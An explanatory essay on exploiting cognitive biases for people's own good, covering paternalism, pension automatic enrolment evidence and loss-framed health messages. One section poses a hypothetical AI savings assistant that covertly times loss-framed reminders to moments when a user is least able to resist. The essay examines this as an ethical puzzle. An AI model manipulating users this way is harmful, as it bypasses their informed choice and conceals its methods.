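# Using people's cognitive biases for their own good: nudges, paternalism and AI systems

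## What does it mean to exploit a bias for someone's own good?

Exploiting a cognitive bias for someone's own good means using a weakness in how they choose to lead them to a better choice. Employers do this when they automatically enrol new staff in a pension and count on most of them never getting round to leaving. A surgeon may do it by telling a patient that 90% of people survive an operation instead of saying that 10% die, which is equally true but more likely to put the patient off. Economists and legal scholars have promoted such methods since the early 2000s, mostly under the name "nudging". Critics object that these methods are still trickery, even when they help the person being tricked. The debate now extends to AI systems, which can tailor the wording and timing of a message to each user.

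### Biases, defaults and nudges

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to judge or choose differently from how the person would after informed reflection. Forgetting to cancel a free trial once is a slip, but someone who forgets every time, and pays for months of services they never wanted, has a bias. The standard is the person's own reflective judgement, not an expert's, so a smoker who knows the risks, has thought them over and carries on is not biased merely because a doctor would choose otherwise. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003), which argues for steering people's choices, uses a similar test. It counts a choice as inferior if the person would have chosen differently with all the relevant facts, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control. This test is hard to apply because nobody has ever made a choice under those conditions.

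A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing, like the ringtone on a new phone. Thaler and Sunstein point out that, in many experiments, people tend to stay with the existing arrangement, whoever set it up. Psychologists call this tendency status quo bias, and one likely cause is inertia, the reluctance to spend time and effort on a change. Defaults therefore matter even in high-stakes decisions, where people who reliably picked what suited them best would switch away from the wrong one.

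Framing means describing the same facts in one way instead of another, as the surgeon does with survival and death rates. Loss framing describes an option by what a person loses by not taking it. For example, "You are losing £20 a month by not insulating your loft" is a loss frame, while "You could save £20 a month by insulating your loft" presents the same sum as a gain.

Defaults and frames are part of choice architecture, which is how options are arranged, described and preset. A cafeteria has a choice architecture because its dishes have to be laid out in some order. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or changing their cost much. Moving the fruit to eye level is a nudge, but banning or taxing dessert is not.

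Many nudges have little to do with bias. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, counts a satellite navigation device as a nudge because it recommends a route and does not penalise a driver who ignores it. It would help even a perfectly rational driver who did not know the roads. Objections to exploiting biases therefore do not apply to many nudges, and a defence of nudging in general does not show that exploiting a bias is acceptable.

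### Paternalism and covert influence

Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person's choice for that person's own good, without asking. Someone who quietly hides a partner's cigarettes to help them quit is being paternalistic. Philosophers often want a stricter definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism* (2002), Gerald Dworkin requires that the act interfere with the person's liberty or autonomy, that it happen without their consent, and that the only motive be their good. A warning label on a cigarette packet fails the first condition. Thaler and Sunstein count any policy as paternalistic if it is meant to influence people's choices in a way that makes those people better off. Dworkin remarks that "benevolence" would describe this equally well. By Thaler and Sunstein's wider definition, a pension default chosen for the employees' benefit is paternalistic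 even though they can opt out.

Two distinctions within paternalism matter for judging such cases. One is between soft and hard paternalism, usually illustrated by John Stuart Mill's example of a person about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop the person only to find out whether they know about the damage, and would let them cross if they do. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to prevent them from crossing even if they know.

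The other distinction is between interfering with the means people choose and interfering with their ends. Dworkin calls the first "weak" paternalism and the second "strong". A driver who cares more about safety than convenience but leaves the seatbelt off has chosen a poor means to their own end, so a rule that makes them buckle up is weak paternalism. A compulsory helmet is strong paternalism for a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in their hair to a lower risk of injury, because it overrides that preference.

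Libertarian paternalism, Thaler and Sunstein's position, seeks to influence only how people pursue their own goals. It holds that institutions may steer people towards what they would judge better for themselves, provided opting out stays easy. Automatic enrolment in a pension fits this description for an employee who wants an income in old age but never fills in the form to join, though it fits less well for one who would rather spend the money while young.

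Influence is covert when the person is unaware of its existence, method or purpose. Dworkin describes an experiment in which office workers paid for their coffee more often when a painting of a pair of eyes hung above the coffee pot. Most of those questioned had not noticed the painting or saw no connection between it and payment. Influence can also be covert when its means are visible. Diners in a cafeteria can see where the fruit is, but they may not know that somebody put it there to change what they eat.

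### Three claims that cannot all be true

With these terms in place, the puzzle takes three short sentences.

1. Exploiting a person's cognitive bias is an illegitimate way to influence them.
2. Automatic pension enrolment exploits a cognitive bias.
3. Automatic pension enrolment is legitimate.

Anyone who accepts two of these claims has to reject the remaining one. If exploiting a bias is always illegitimate and automatic enrolment exploits a bias, then automatic enrolment is illegitimate. The claims contradict each other only if claim 1 allows no exceptions. "Exploiting a bias is usually illegitimate" would be compatible with the other two, but anyone who says this has to explain what makes the exceptions different.

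Claim 1 is widely accepted, and AI developers and researchers now write it into rules for their systems. Anthropic tells its Claude models never to convince people through techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on instilling values in a model from the start of its training, lists exploiting cognitive biases as a violation of "non-manipulation", alongside dark patterns (interface designs that trick users). Neither rule makes an exception for influence that benefits the person.

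Claim 2 rests on how automatic enrolment works. Employees used to have to return a form to join the pension, and inertia kept many of them out. Under automatic enrolment they have to act in order to leave, so the same inertia keeps them in. At one company, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when joining became the default. Hausman (2022) makes the general point in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that paternalistic nudges aim to correct flaws in deliberation by relying on the mechanisms that produce those flaws. Thaler and Sunstein acknowledge a rival explanation, that employees may take the default as a sign that somebody has thought about what suits most people. Following apparent advice need not be a bias. But Thaler and Sunstein still suspect that inertia is the main reason people stay with defaults.

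Thaler and Sunstein argue that automatic enrolment is paternalistic but unobjectionable, because it forces nobody to do anything. The public seems comfortable with similar measures. In a survey that Sunstein reports, Hagman and colleagues asked 952 people in Sweden and the United States about eight nudges. Over three quarters in each country accepted rearranging a cafeteria to favour healthy food. Fewer than half of the Americans accepted making everyone an organ donor unless they opted out, and fewer than half accepted automatically adding a carbon fee to the price of a flight. Sunstein thinks people object when choice architects use inertia or inattention against them. The survey alone cannot establish this, because organ donation is also more morally sensitive than cafeteria food. Sunstein also says that public approval does not settle an ethical question. Still, the pattern suggests that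 many people judge a default partly by who gains from it.

### Three ways out

One response is to deny claim 2 and say that automatic enrolment does not exploit a bias. Sunstein rejects the idea that nudges exist mainly to take advantage of people's biases. A default simplifies life, and even a busy employee with no bias might welcome one. A reminder responds to inattention without exploiting it. This argument is persuasive for reminders and navigation devices but less so for pensions, where much of the rise in membership probably comes from people who would otherwise not have got round to filling in the form. Sunstein allows that inertia might strengthen a nudge's effect. That is enough for a defender of claim 2, since an employer can have a good reason for setting a default and still rely on a bias for most of the result.

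Someone who accepts claims 2 and 3 can instead reject claim 1 as a universal rule and hold that the benefit excuses the method. On this view, even if the pension provider and the seller of unwanted subscriptions both rely on inertia, the moral difference is whether the customer benefits.

The remaining option is to give up claim 3 and conclude that automatic enrolment is wrong, however popular. Dworkin gives one reason to think so. Ideally, people act because they recognise good reasons for acting, and an employee who stays in a pension out of inertia does not. The experience may even reinforce the habit of accepting whatever is already in place, since the habit has worked out well. Those who take this position need not bring back the old form, because an employer can require every new employee to say yes or no. Thaler and Sunstein report that such a rule raised enrolment above the opt-in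 level, though by less than automatic enrolment did. They also point out that the rule is itself partly paternalistic, because it overrides people who would prefer not to choose.

### Two versions of the paternalistic exception

The paternalistic exception is the claim that exploiting a bias is acceptable when it serves the interests of the person influenced. It does not cover the organ-donor rule, whose benefits go to other people. The claim is also ambiguous, because "serves" could mean that the influence actually benefits the person or only that it is intended to.

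People who say it is acceptable to exploit a bias for someone's own good may mean either that doing so isn't manipulation or that it is manipulation but is justified. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion, and philosophers disagree about what else it involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from that of when manipulation is wrong. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, similarly distinguishes what is wrong with manipulation from when it might be justified anyway.

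One version of the exception holds that influence isn't manipulation if it benefits the person. This requires a definition of manipulation that takes the person's interests into account, such as the one proposed by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. She says manipulation makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically against their self-interest, or likely to be in the circumstances. Influence that reliably helps people would then tend not to count as manipulation.

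In the justified-manipulation version, the person was manipulated and the benefit made it permissible. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) allows for this by defining an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The definition doesn't mention harm, so whether an act was manipulative is a separate question from whether it was justified. Sunstein's examples include police officers who manipulate would-be kidnappers and, closer to paternalism, a smoker who desperately wants to quit and benefits greatly from being manipulated.

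The two versions can approve the same act but have different consequences. If a helpful default is not manipulation, whoever sets it has no need to look for another method to avoid manipulating people. If it is manipulation with an excuse, there is usually still some objection to it, and an honest method that worked nearly as well would be preferable. A trivial benefit may also not be enough to excuse it. A problem with the no-manipulation version is that nobody can tell whether an influence was manipulative without first working out whether it was good for the person.

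### An AI savings assistant

An imaginary case is harder for these positions than the pension. An AI assistant runs inside a banking app, which the user installed for general help with money. By default, the assistant sets up a monthly transfer from the user's current account into savings, which the user can cancel at any time with a few taps. Each month it sends a reminder, worded as a loss, that cancelling now will cost the user a stated amount of savings by the end of the year. It sends the reminder at the hour when the user is least likely to object, which it has worked out from their past responses. The user saves more than before, but nobody tells them why the transfer was already set up, why the reminder is worded as a loss, or why it arrives when it does.

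Much of the technology exists. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) reports a field study in which an AI agent built on a large language model used each participant's usage data and profile to write weekly messages urging them to save electricity and hot water. Every message contained a usage report, a personal suggestion, an everyday scenario and a comparison that put the likely savings in familiar terms. Readers could see what those messages were for. Readers of the savings reminder can also see its purpose, up to a point, but they cannot see how the assistant chose the wording or the timing.

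Some of the assistant's three methods are easier to defend than others. The preset transfer resembles the pension default and can be defended as Sunstein defends defaults, on the grounds that it simplifies life. The loss-framed reminder is at least true, and it tells the user something they may want to know. Neither defence applies to the choice of hour, which gives the user no information, saves them no trouble, and works only because their resistance is low at that time. Someone who thinks the pension scheme exploits no bias would struggle to say the same of the choice of hour.

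Defenders of the paternalistic exception have to decide whether benefiting the user means an influence isn't manipulation, or only justifies the manipulation. On the first view, choosing an hour when the user is tired is no more suspect than setting a default, provided the user really gains. On the second, the assistant's designers have to explain why they didn't wait until the user was wide awake and simply ask how much to save. A critic who rejects the exception can condemn the whole arrangement, but must then either condemn automatic enrolment too or find a relevant difference between the two. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) also questions whether a system that merely simulates understanding could ever permissibly influence people's choices for their own good.

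*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that similar interventions by AI agents may differ morally according to whose interests they serve, what the user understands, and whether they preserve autonomous choice. In the savings case, the assistant may serve the user's interests while the user understands very little of what it is doing, so the first two considerations may support different judgments. The case also stipulates only that the user saves more, and a user with credit card debt at 20% interest could well be worse off for every pound the assistant moves into savings.

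## How does automatic pension enrolment work, and how much does it raise saving?

Automatic enrolment puts employees into a pension unless they opt out. Everything else about the pension can stay the same, including the employer's contribution, the choice of investments and the right to leave. The change can more than double membership within months. It adds much less to what people have saved years later, partly because employees who have to sign up themselves tend to catch up, and partly because many people withdraw the money when they change jobs.

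### What happens to an employee who does nothing

In the United States, the usual workplace scheme is the 401(k), a tax-advantaged retirement account to which employees contribute a share of each paycheck. The employer often adds a "match", for example 50 cents for every dollar the employee contributes, up to 6% of salary. Under opt-in enrolment, new employees have to sign up, choose a contribution rate and choose investments. Until they do, they contribute nothing and receive no match.

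Under automatic enrolment, also called opt-out, the employer signs the employee up at a preset contribution rate and puts the money into a preset fund. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) review their own 25 years of research in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* and report that the rate is usually between 3% and 6% of gross pay. These terms apply unless the employee acts to change the rate, pick other investments or leave the plan.

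British law requires employers to enrol staff in a pension automatically if they are between 22 and state pension age and earn at least £10,000 a year. At Nest, the large pension provider that the government set up for this purpose, new members hear first from their employer, and then Nest posts them a letter and a brochure explaining how to leave. They have a month to opt out and get a full refund. After that, contributions continue. Since 2019, the legal minimum has been 8% of earnings within a set band, with at least 3% coming from the employer and the rest from the employee and tax relief. Anyone who opts out loses the employer's share, so some people may stay because they want that money rather than because of a bias.

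### Why people stay with the default

Economists have four main explanations for why people stay with a default. People may put off changing it, want to avoid the effort, read it as advice, or judge other contribution rates against it. It matters which explanation is right because automatic enrolment exploits a bias only to the extent that it works through a tendency people would correct on reflection.

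Procrastination is the clearest case of a bias. In a 2001 survey at a large US employer, 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. Beshears and colleagues describe a company that first required new employees to state a contribution rate by a deadline, then switched to ordinary opt-in enrolment. Participation among employees three months after being hired was 28 percentage points higher under the deadline than under opt-in. The opt-in group took two and a half years to reach the same level. Most of these employees apparently wanted to join but put it off.

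It is harder to say whether avoiding effort is a bias. Changing a contribution means finding the form, working out a sensible rate and perhaps asking for advice. When two large employers gave a simplified form to staff who had not joined, letting them tick one box to accept a preselected rate and fund, participation in this group rose by 10 to 20 percentage points within three months. Avoiding effort is not a bias if the effort outweighs what is at stake, as it might for someone who expects to leave the job soon. It looks more like one when an employee gives up thousands of pounds in employer contributions to avoid an hour of paperwork.

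Effort and procrastination can also combine through present bias, the tendency to give the present more weight than one would on reflection. The paperwork has to be done today but the pension is thirty years away, so even a small chore can seem worth postponing every day. Goda, Levy and colleagues linked pension records to survey answers in *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment* and found that present bias predicted passivity under automatic enrolment. Under opt-in, financial literacy mattered instead.

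Some employees may instead be treating the default as advice, which need not be a bias. Evidence from Germany suggests this cannot be the whole explanation. In *Opt-in or Opt-out*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter studied low-income employees whom Germany began enrolling automatically in its public pension. The default had more effect on those who did not know whether they were enrolled, and who could therefore hardly have been treating it as advice.

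The reference-point explanation relies on loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Pension contributions feel like a cut in take-home pay when an employee has to choose them, but not when they have been deducted since the first payslip. This difference in reaction would be a bias if the employee, after thinking it over, would want the same pension however the form was set up.

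Choukhmane (2019), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found a way to test loss aversion against the cost of opting out. Suppose a worker earns w, faces a default rate d and contributes a share s of pay. Choosing any rate other than the default costs k, in money or trouble. The worker picks the s that gives the highest value of

u((1 − s)w − k) + δV(s) if s differs from d, or

u((1 − s)w) + δV(s) if s equals d.

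Here u is the value of spending money now, V(s) is the value of having the savings later, and δ is the weight the worker puts on the future. A worker who would ideally contribute 1% may accept a 3% default because it is close enough. If the employer raises the default to 6%, the mismatch outweighs k, and the worker drops to 1%. A higher default should therefore lead more people to contribute very little or leave the scheme.

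Loss aversion predicts the opposite, because once the default is 6%, contributing 4% or 5% no longer feels like a loss and should become more attractive compared with 1% or nothing. Choukhmane tested both predictions on 159,216 recently hired workers at 86 US firms that had raised an existing default. Participation fell by nearly one percentage point for each percentage point added to the default. When the default rose from 3% to 6%, workers also became about three percentage points more likely to contribute only 1% or 2%.

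These results are evidence against loss aversion being the main reason people stay with a pension default. They do not show how much of the remaining effect comes from bias, because k includes the real effort of filling in a form as well as the mental effort of paying attention, and present bias makes both seem larger. The evidence on procrastination is strong enough to show that automatic enrolment works partly through a bias, but none of these studies measures how large that part is.

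### The early results

The best-known early study, published by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in 2001, compared employees hired before and after a large US company introduced automatic enrolment. Among those who had worked there for 3 to 15 months, participation was 37% under opt-in and 86% under automatic enrolment. Thaler and Sunstein, using the same study, give the opt-in figure as 49%. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled workers had kept both the preset contribution rate and the preset investments. Later work at other large employers found that automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points six months after hiring, but by only 31 to 34 points after three years.

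The same inertia can keep people at a contribution rate that is too low. Beshears and colleagues describe an employer that raised its default from 3% to 6%, the lowest rate that earned the full employer match. The table shows how much employees were contributing after 15 to 24 months.

| Default when hired | Contributing 3% | Contributing 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28% | 24% |
| 6% | 4% | 49% |

Hardly anyone chose 3% when it was not the default, so most of the 28% who were contributing 3% would probably have ended up at another rate if the employer had set up the form differently. Many of them were missing part of the employer's matching contribution. Some may have saved less than they would have with no default, since people who have to enrol themselves sometimes pick a higher rate.

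Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow to raise pension contributions that start low. Employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. Agreeing doesn't reduce their pay today, which gets round present bias. Their take-home pay never falls, so they don't feel a loss, and after they join, inertia keeps the increases going. In the first trial, reported in 2004, 78% of the employees offered the plan joined, and 80% of those who joined were still in it at the fourth pay rise. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. Because these employees volunteered, some might have raised their contributions anyway.

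Employers then made such increases the default, a practice known as automatic escalation. In a later study, Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler reported that take-up rose from about 25% to about 85% when employees had to opt out rather than opt in. Most of their data ended before the first increase was due, so they could seldom check whether contributions rose as scheduled, and they counted employees who had not yet opted out as having accepted.

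### How the first estimates shrank

Some of the economists who did the early research have since revised its conclusions. In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. Each policy applied only to people hired after a certain date. This created a natural experiment, because the hiring date sorted similar employees into groups much as a researcher would. The team compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Four firms introduced automatic enrolment alone, two added automatic escalation to a scheme that already had automatic enrolment, and three introduced both at once.

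Earlier studies had mostly looked at people who were still with the firm. Choi and colleagues included those who left, subtracted what people withdrew, and counted a scheduled increase only if it happened. They first worked out what each employee's account would hold if investments always returned 5% a year. With the balance b measured as a share of annual salary, each month adds a contribution to what was there before:

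b(this month) = 1.05^(1/12) × b(last month) + c(1 + mv)/12

In this formula c is the employee's contribution rate, m is the employer's match, and v is the share of the match that the employee is entitled to keep on leaving. After taking off withdrawals, they asked what constant contribution rate, with no match and no withdrawals, would have produced the same final balance over the T months the person worked there:

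c* = 12 × b(final) × (1.05^(1/12) − 1) / (1.05^(T/12) − 1)

The average of c* across everyone hired in a given year measures how much of their pay becomes lasting retirement savings, assuming that people who leave behave the same way at a similar employer.

At the four firms with automatic enrolment alone, the estimated effect shrank at every step, as Beshears and colleagues set out in their review.

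| What the estimate includes | Rise in saving, as a share of income |
|---|---|
| First year's contributions, assumed to continue | 2.2 points |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8 points |
| Employer contributions lost on leaving | 1.5 points |
| Withdrawals | 0.6 points |

The drop from 2.2 to 1.8 points comes mostly from employees who had to opt in raising their contributions faster than those who were enrolled automatically. At the firm with the highest default, 5%, the gap between the two groups' average contributions fell from 2.3% of income just after the opt-out deadline to 0.6% by the end of the first year. The gap nearly closed even though a larger share of the automatically enrolled employees were still members at that point, which suggests that the default led some employees to contribute less than they would otherwise have chosen.

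Job changes further reduce the effect on saving. Between 43% and 90% of new employees left within five years, depending on the firm. At many firms, employees who leave before completing a qualifying period, often three years, forfeit some or all of the employer's matching contributions. Others leave before automatic enrolment takes effect. One firm had lost about a fifth of its new hires by the fourth month, when they first became eligible to join.

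Withdrawals reduce the gain in saving the most. On average, employees cashed out 42% of their balances when they left a job. During the years of the study, an employer could close a departing employee's account without consent and send a cheque if it held less than $1,000, and almost all the money in such small accounts left the pension system. Someone earning $30,000 who contributes 3% for a year puts in about $900. If they then leave without a right to the employer's match and spend the cheque, their lasting saving is zero, although they appear in the participation figures for the whole year. Automatic enrolment creates many accounts of this size. Cashing out may still be the right decision for someone between jobs who has rent to pay.

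Adding automatic escalation to automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.2% of income, or 0.3% in the version of the study that came out four months earlier. Introducing both policies together raised saving by 0.8% of income. Far fewer people accepted the scheduled increases than the 85% reported before. Across 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Many who accepted would have raised their contributions at about the same pace without automatic escalation.

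The pension company Vanguard reports higher acceptance among its own customers, around 60%. When Choi and colleagues assumed that rate, their estimate of the effect of escalation alone rose to 0.9% of income, still well below the early projections. The estimate also generously assumes that none of the extra increases would have happened anyway.

The increase of 0.6% of pay is about $300 a year for someone earning $50,000, and roughly a fifth of what opt-in employees at the nine firms were saving. Nine firms are a small sample, so a larger one could give a noticeably different average. The figure also reflects American rules that make it easy to withdraw savings when changing jobs, so it is probably too low for countries that lock pension savings until later life.

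### Saving over a working life

No country has had automatic enrolment long enough for researchers to follow members from age 25 to retirement, so Choukhmane built a mathematical model of a whole working life, in which people earn, save, borrow, change jobs and sometimes lose them. He set the model's parameters using data from 34 US firms that had switched from opt-in to automatic enrolment with a 3% default contribution. Each firm matched 50% of employees' contributions up to 6% of pay.

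At these firms, the median worker who had to opt in had contributed about as much in total within three years of being hired as the median worker who was enrolled automatically. An employee who contributes nothing in the first year and 6% in the second ends up with similar savings, and a similar employer match, to one who contributes 3% in both years. Delaying enrolment therefore costs workers less than it seems to, and a modest reluctance to fill in forms is enough to explain why they delay. Choukhmane estimates the cost of changing a contribution at about $250, whereas earlier researchers, who ignored catching up, needed estimates in the thousands of dollars to explain the delay.

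Automatic enrolment can also reduce saving in the next job. Choukhmane followed British workers who moved to an employer that still used opt-in. Those whose previous employer had been subject to automatic enrolment were 13 percentage points less likely to join the new pension than colleagues who had come from an opt-in firm, and their contributions were lower by 0.35% of pay. This suggests that automatic enrolment had not taught them a habit of saving, which would have raised their contributions. They may have felt less need to save because they already had a pension, or may have expected the new employer to enrol them too. The effect disappears when the next employer also enrols people automatically, so it matters less as automatic enrolment becomes universal.

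When the model simulates these patterns over a lifetime, automatic enrolment makes almost no difference to most people's wealth. The exception is people with low lifetime earnings, because $250 is a larger share of their income and so a stronger reason to leave things as they are. Among the quarter of workers who had contributed least, the gains persisted after three years. The final version, Choukhmane (2025), likewise found modest average gains at 36 months but a significant fall in savings inequality.

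The gain for low earners may be smaller than the model implies. In the model, people can withdraw pension money only while they are unemployed, but in practice Americans often cash out when moving straight from one job to another, and small accounts are the most affected. At the firms with automatic enrolment that Choi and colleagues studied, the policy cut the share of employees with no retirement saving by 25 percentage points before accounting for withdrawals, and by about half as much, 12 points, afterwards.

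### Do enrolled workers borrow more?

Automatic enrolment adds less to people's wealth if they borrow to make up for their smaller payslips. *Borrowing to Save*, by Beshears, Choi and colleagues, was the first study to link pension records with credit files, and it found little sign of such borrowing. When the US Army began automatically enrolling new civilian staff at 3% of pay, their pension contributions over four years rose by a total of 4.1% of annual salary. Their credit scores and most kinds of debt did not change significantly, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate increase in debt.

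A much larger British study did find that automatic enrolment increased debt. The government introduced the policy gradually, and the regulator set small firms' starting dates by the last two digits of their payroll tax number, which made the order effectively random. Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt*, used this to compare people at about 160,000 employers with 2 to 29 staff. In their revised figures, each month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average member's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans. The new debt equals about a fifth of the extra pension saving, but about half of what members paid in themselves, because employers and tax relief supplied the rest of the saving.

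Other results from the same study give little reason to think that members got into financial trouble. They became slightly more likely to have a mortgage, which gives the borrower a house as well as a debt. After 41 months, the share who had defaulted on a loan in the previous six years was 1.6 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and credit scores had risen a little. Some members may have borrowed sensibly against their employer's new pension contributions. Others may have kept spending as before without noticing that their take-home pay had dropped, and the data cannot distinguish between the two groups.

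Credit files also don't show whether people are running down their savings accounts. *The Effect of Increasing Retirement Saving on Consumption, Balance Sheets, and Welfare* (Choukhmane and Palmer, 2025) uses bank records that do, covering the period when Britain's minimum contribution rose in stages from 2% to 8% of salary. On average, people covered only a third of the increase by spending less. The rest came from borrowing and from saving less elsewhere. People with little money in the bank mostly cut their spending, while those with plenty moved existing savings from one account to another. A pension default therefore seems to create the most new saving among people with the least cash to spare, who also feel the cut in their take-home pay most.

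### National schemes

Italy, Lithuania, New Zealand, Poland, Turkey and the United Kingdom have introduced automatic enrolment nationally. The United States now requires it, together with automatic escalation, in most new 401(k) plans. In Britain, the share of eligible private-sector staff who belong to a workplace pension rose from a little over 40% in 2012 to 89% in 2024, according to *Automatic enrolment*, a report by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS). Official figures for 2025 put membership at 90% of all eligible employees, or 22.6 million people. The share of new savers who opt out has risen slightly, to between 11% and 12%, according to Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher*.

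Pension participation is lower at small employers. *What can we learn about automatic enrollment into pensions from small employers* (2025) reports that automatic enrolment raised participation there by 44 percentage points, compared with 37 at larger firms, but only to 70%. At private firms with fewer than five staff, about 55% of eligible employees were saving in 2025.

The German scheme had a weaker effect. Participation rose by 23 percentage points, but most of the people enrolled opted out. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues conclude that defaults have less effect when there is little to gain from staying, the options are simple and leaving is easy.

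In Britain, the debate has shifted from how many people save to how much they save. The Second Pensions Commission, which the government appointed to review the system, estimated in its 2026 interim report that 15 million people of working age are saving too little for retirement. Some in the pensions industry want the minimum contribution to rise from 8% to 12%. The government has ruled out any change during the current Parliament, according to *Britain is undersaving for retirement warns Pensions Commission*. The commission will make its final recommendations in early 2027.

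## Do loss-framed health messages and incentives change behaviour?

Loss framing changes behaviour far less reliably than a pension default does. Health messages that stress the losses from not acting are about as effective as those that stress the gains from acting. Giving people money and taking some back whenever they miss a goal gets them to walk more, at least while the payments last. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the framing and how much from the money.

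People often confuse loss-framed messages with loss-framed incentives. A loss-framed message, such as "If you skip this test, you risk finding a cancer too late", changes only the wording. A loss-framed incentive also changes what the person ends up with, because somebody is paying them, so evidence that such incentives work is not evidence that loss-framed messages do.

### Why a loss should weigh more than a gain

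Both uses draw on loss aversion, an idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, usually what they already have. A change of x has the value

v(x) = x^α if x is a gain, or

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α if x is a loss.

The exponent α is below 1, so each extra pound matters a little less than the one before. The loss-aversion coefficient λ is 1 when losses and gains weigh the same, and above 1 when losses weigh more.

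Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. For small sums, the curvature parameter α makes little difference and can be set to 1. A £10 bonus is then worth 10 and a £10 penalty is worth −19.55, so the penalty should motivate people about as much as a £20 bonus.

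Other estimates of λ are lower. In a 2021 version of their paper, Brown and colleagues describe a smaller meta-analysis that reanalysed the original data behind 19 estimates and arrived at 1.31, which would make the £10 penalty worth only about £13. Of the 185 studies they counted, 154 used money as the reward and only two used health. The coefficient is a reasonable guide to how people feel about losing £10, but a warning about a missed test may not have the same force.

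### Losses for screening, gains for sunscreen

The psychologists Alexander Rothman and Peter Salovey made a more specific prediction than loss aversion alone, which would suggest that loss-framed messages always work better. Their prediction relies on α instead of λ. When α is below 1, value flattens as gains or losses grow. Suppose α is 0.88, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate. A certain £50 has a value of 31.3, while a 50% chance of £100 has half of 57.5, or 28.8, so people prefer the certain gain. A certain loss of £50 has a value of −31.3λ, while a 50% chance of losing £100 has a value of −28.8λ, so people prefer to gamble. (These sums leave out prospect theory's separate adjustment for how people perceive probabilities.) *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates and found this flattening for both gains and losses.

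In *Shaping perceptions to motivate healthy behavior* (1997), Rothman and Salovey applied the pattern to health advice. They argued that loss-framed messages should work better for encouraging people to detect disease, and gain-framed messages for encouraging them to prevent it. A screening test feels risky because it may bring bad news, so people should be more willing to take it when they are thinking about losses. Using sunscreen feels safe, so a message about gains should be more persuasive.

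Experiments on gambles only loosely support predictions about health leaflets. In the laboratory, people choose between two options with stated probabilities, whereas a leaflet recommends one action and seldom gives exact odds. People may also differ in whether a test feels risky. Someone who expects a normal result may think of a mammogram as reassurance.

An early trial nevertheless supported the prediction. In *The Effects of Message Framing on Mammography Utilization* (1995), Banks, Salovey and colleagues recruited 133 women aged 40 or over who were not keeping up with recommended breast screening. Each woman watched one of two videos containing the same facts, one stressing the benefits of having a mammogram and the other the risks of not having one. Women who saw the loss-framed video were more likely to have a mammogram within 12 months.

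A larger test in an ordinary hospital did not confirm this. In *Message Framing and Mammography Screening*, Finney and Iannotti sent reminder letters to 929 women in rural Ohio and Indiana who were due for an annual mammogram. One group received the hospital's standard letter. The others received the same letter with added statements about gains or losses, some of which came from the earlier videos. The researchers expected the loss-framed letter to work best for women with a family history of breast cancer, because they presumably cared more about the subject. The table shows the share of women who attended within two months.

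| Letter | Family history of breast cancer | No family history |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54% | 40% |
| Gain-framed | 40% | 40% |
| Loss-framed | 47% | 40% |

Wording made no difference to women without a family history. Among women with a family history, the loss-framed letter did somewhat better than the gain-framed letter, but the hospital's plain reminder did better than both. This group had only about 100 women per letter, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

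### Hundreds of comparisons

*The Relative Persuasiveness of Gain-Framed and Loss-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Detection* (O'Keefe and Jensen, 2009) combined 53 comparisons of the two frames in messages about screening, involving 9,145 people. Loss frames were more persuasive, but the correlation between framing and persuasion was only 0.04. If half of all recipients follow the advice, that corresponds to 52 in 100 with the loss frame and 48 in 100 with the gain frame. Breast cancer was the only disease for which the advantage was statistically significant.

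Their method may understate the effect on behaviour, because they averaged it with effects on attitudes and intentions, and used immediate results even when a trial also reported later ones. The 1995 mammography trial therefore counts as showing almost no effect (a correlation of 0.011 in favour of the loss frame), although its main finding was about who went for screening months later.

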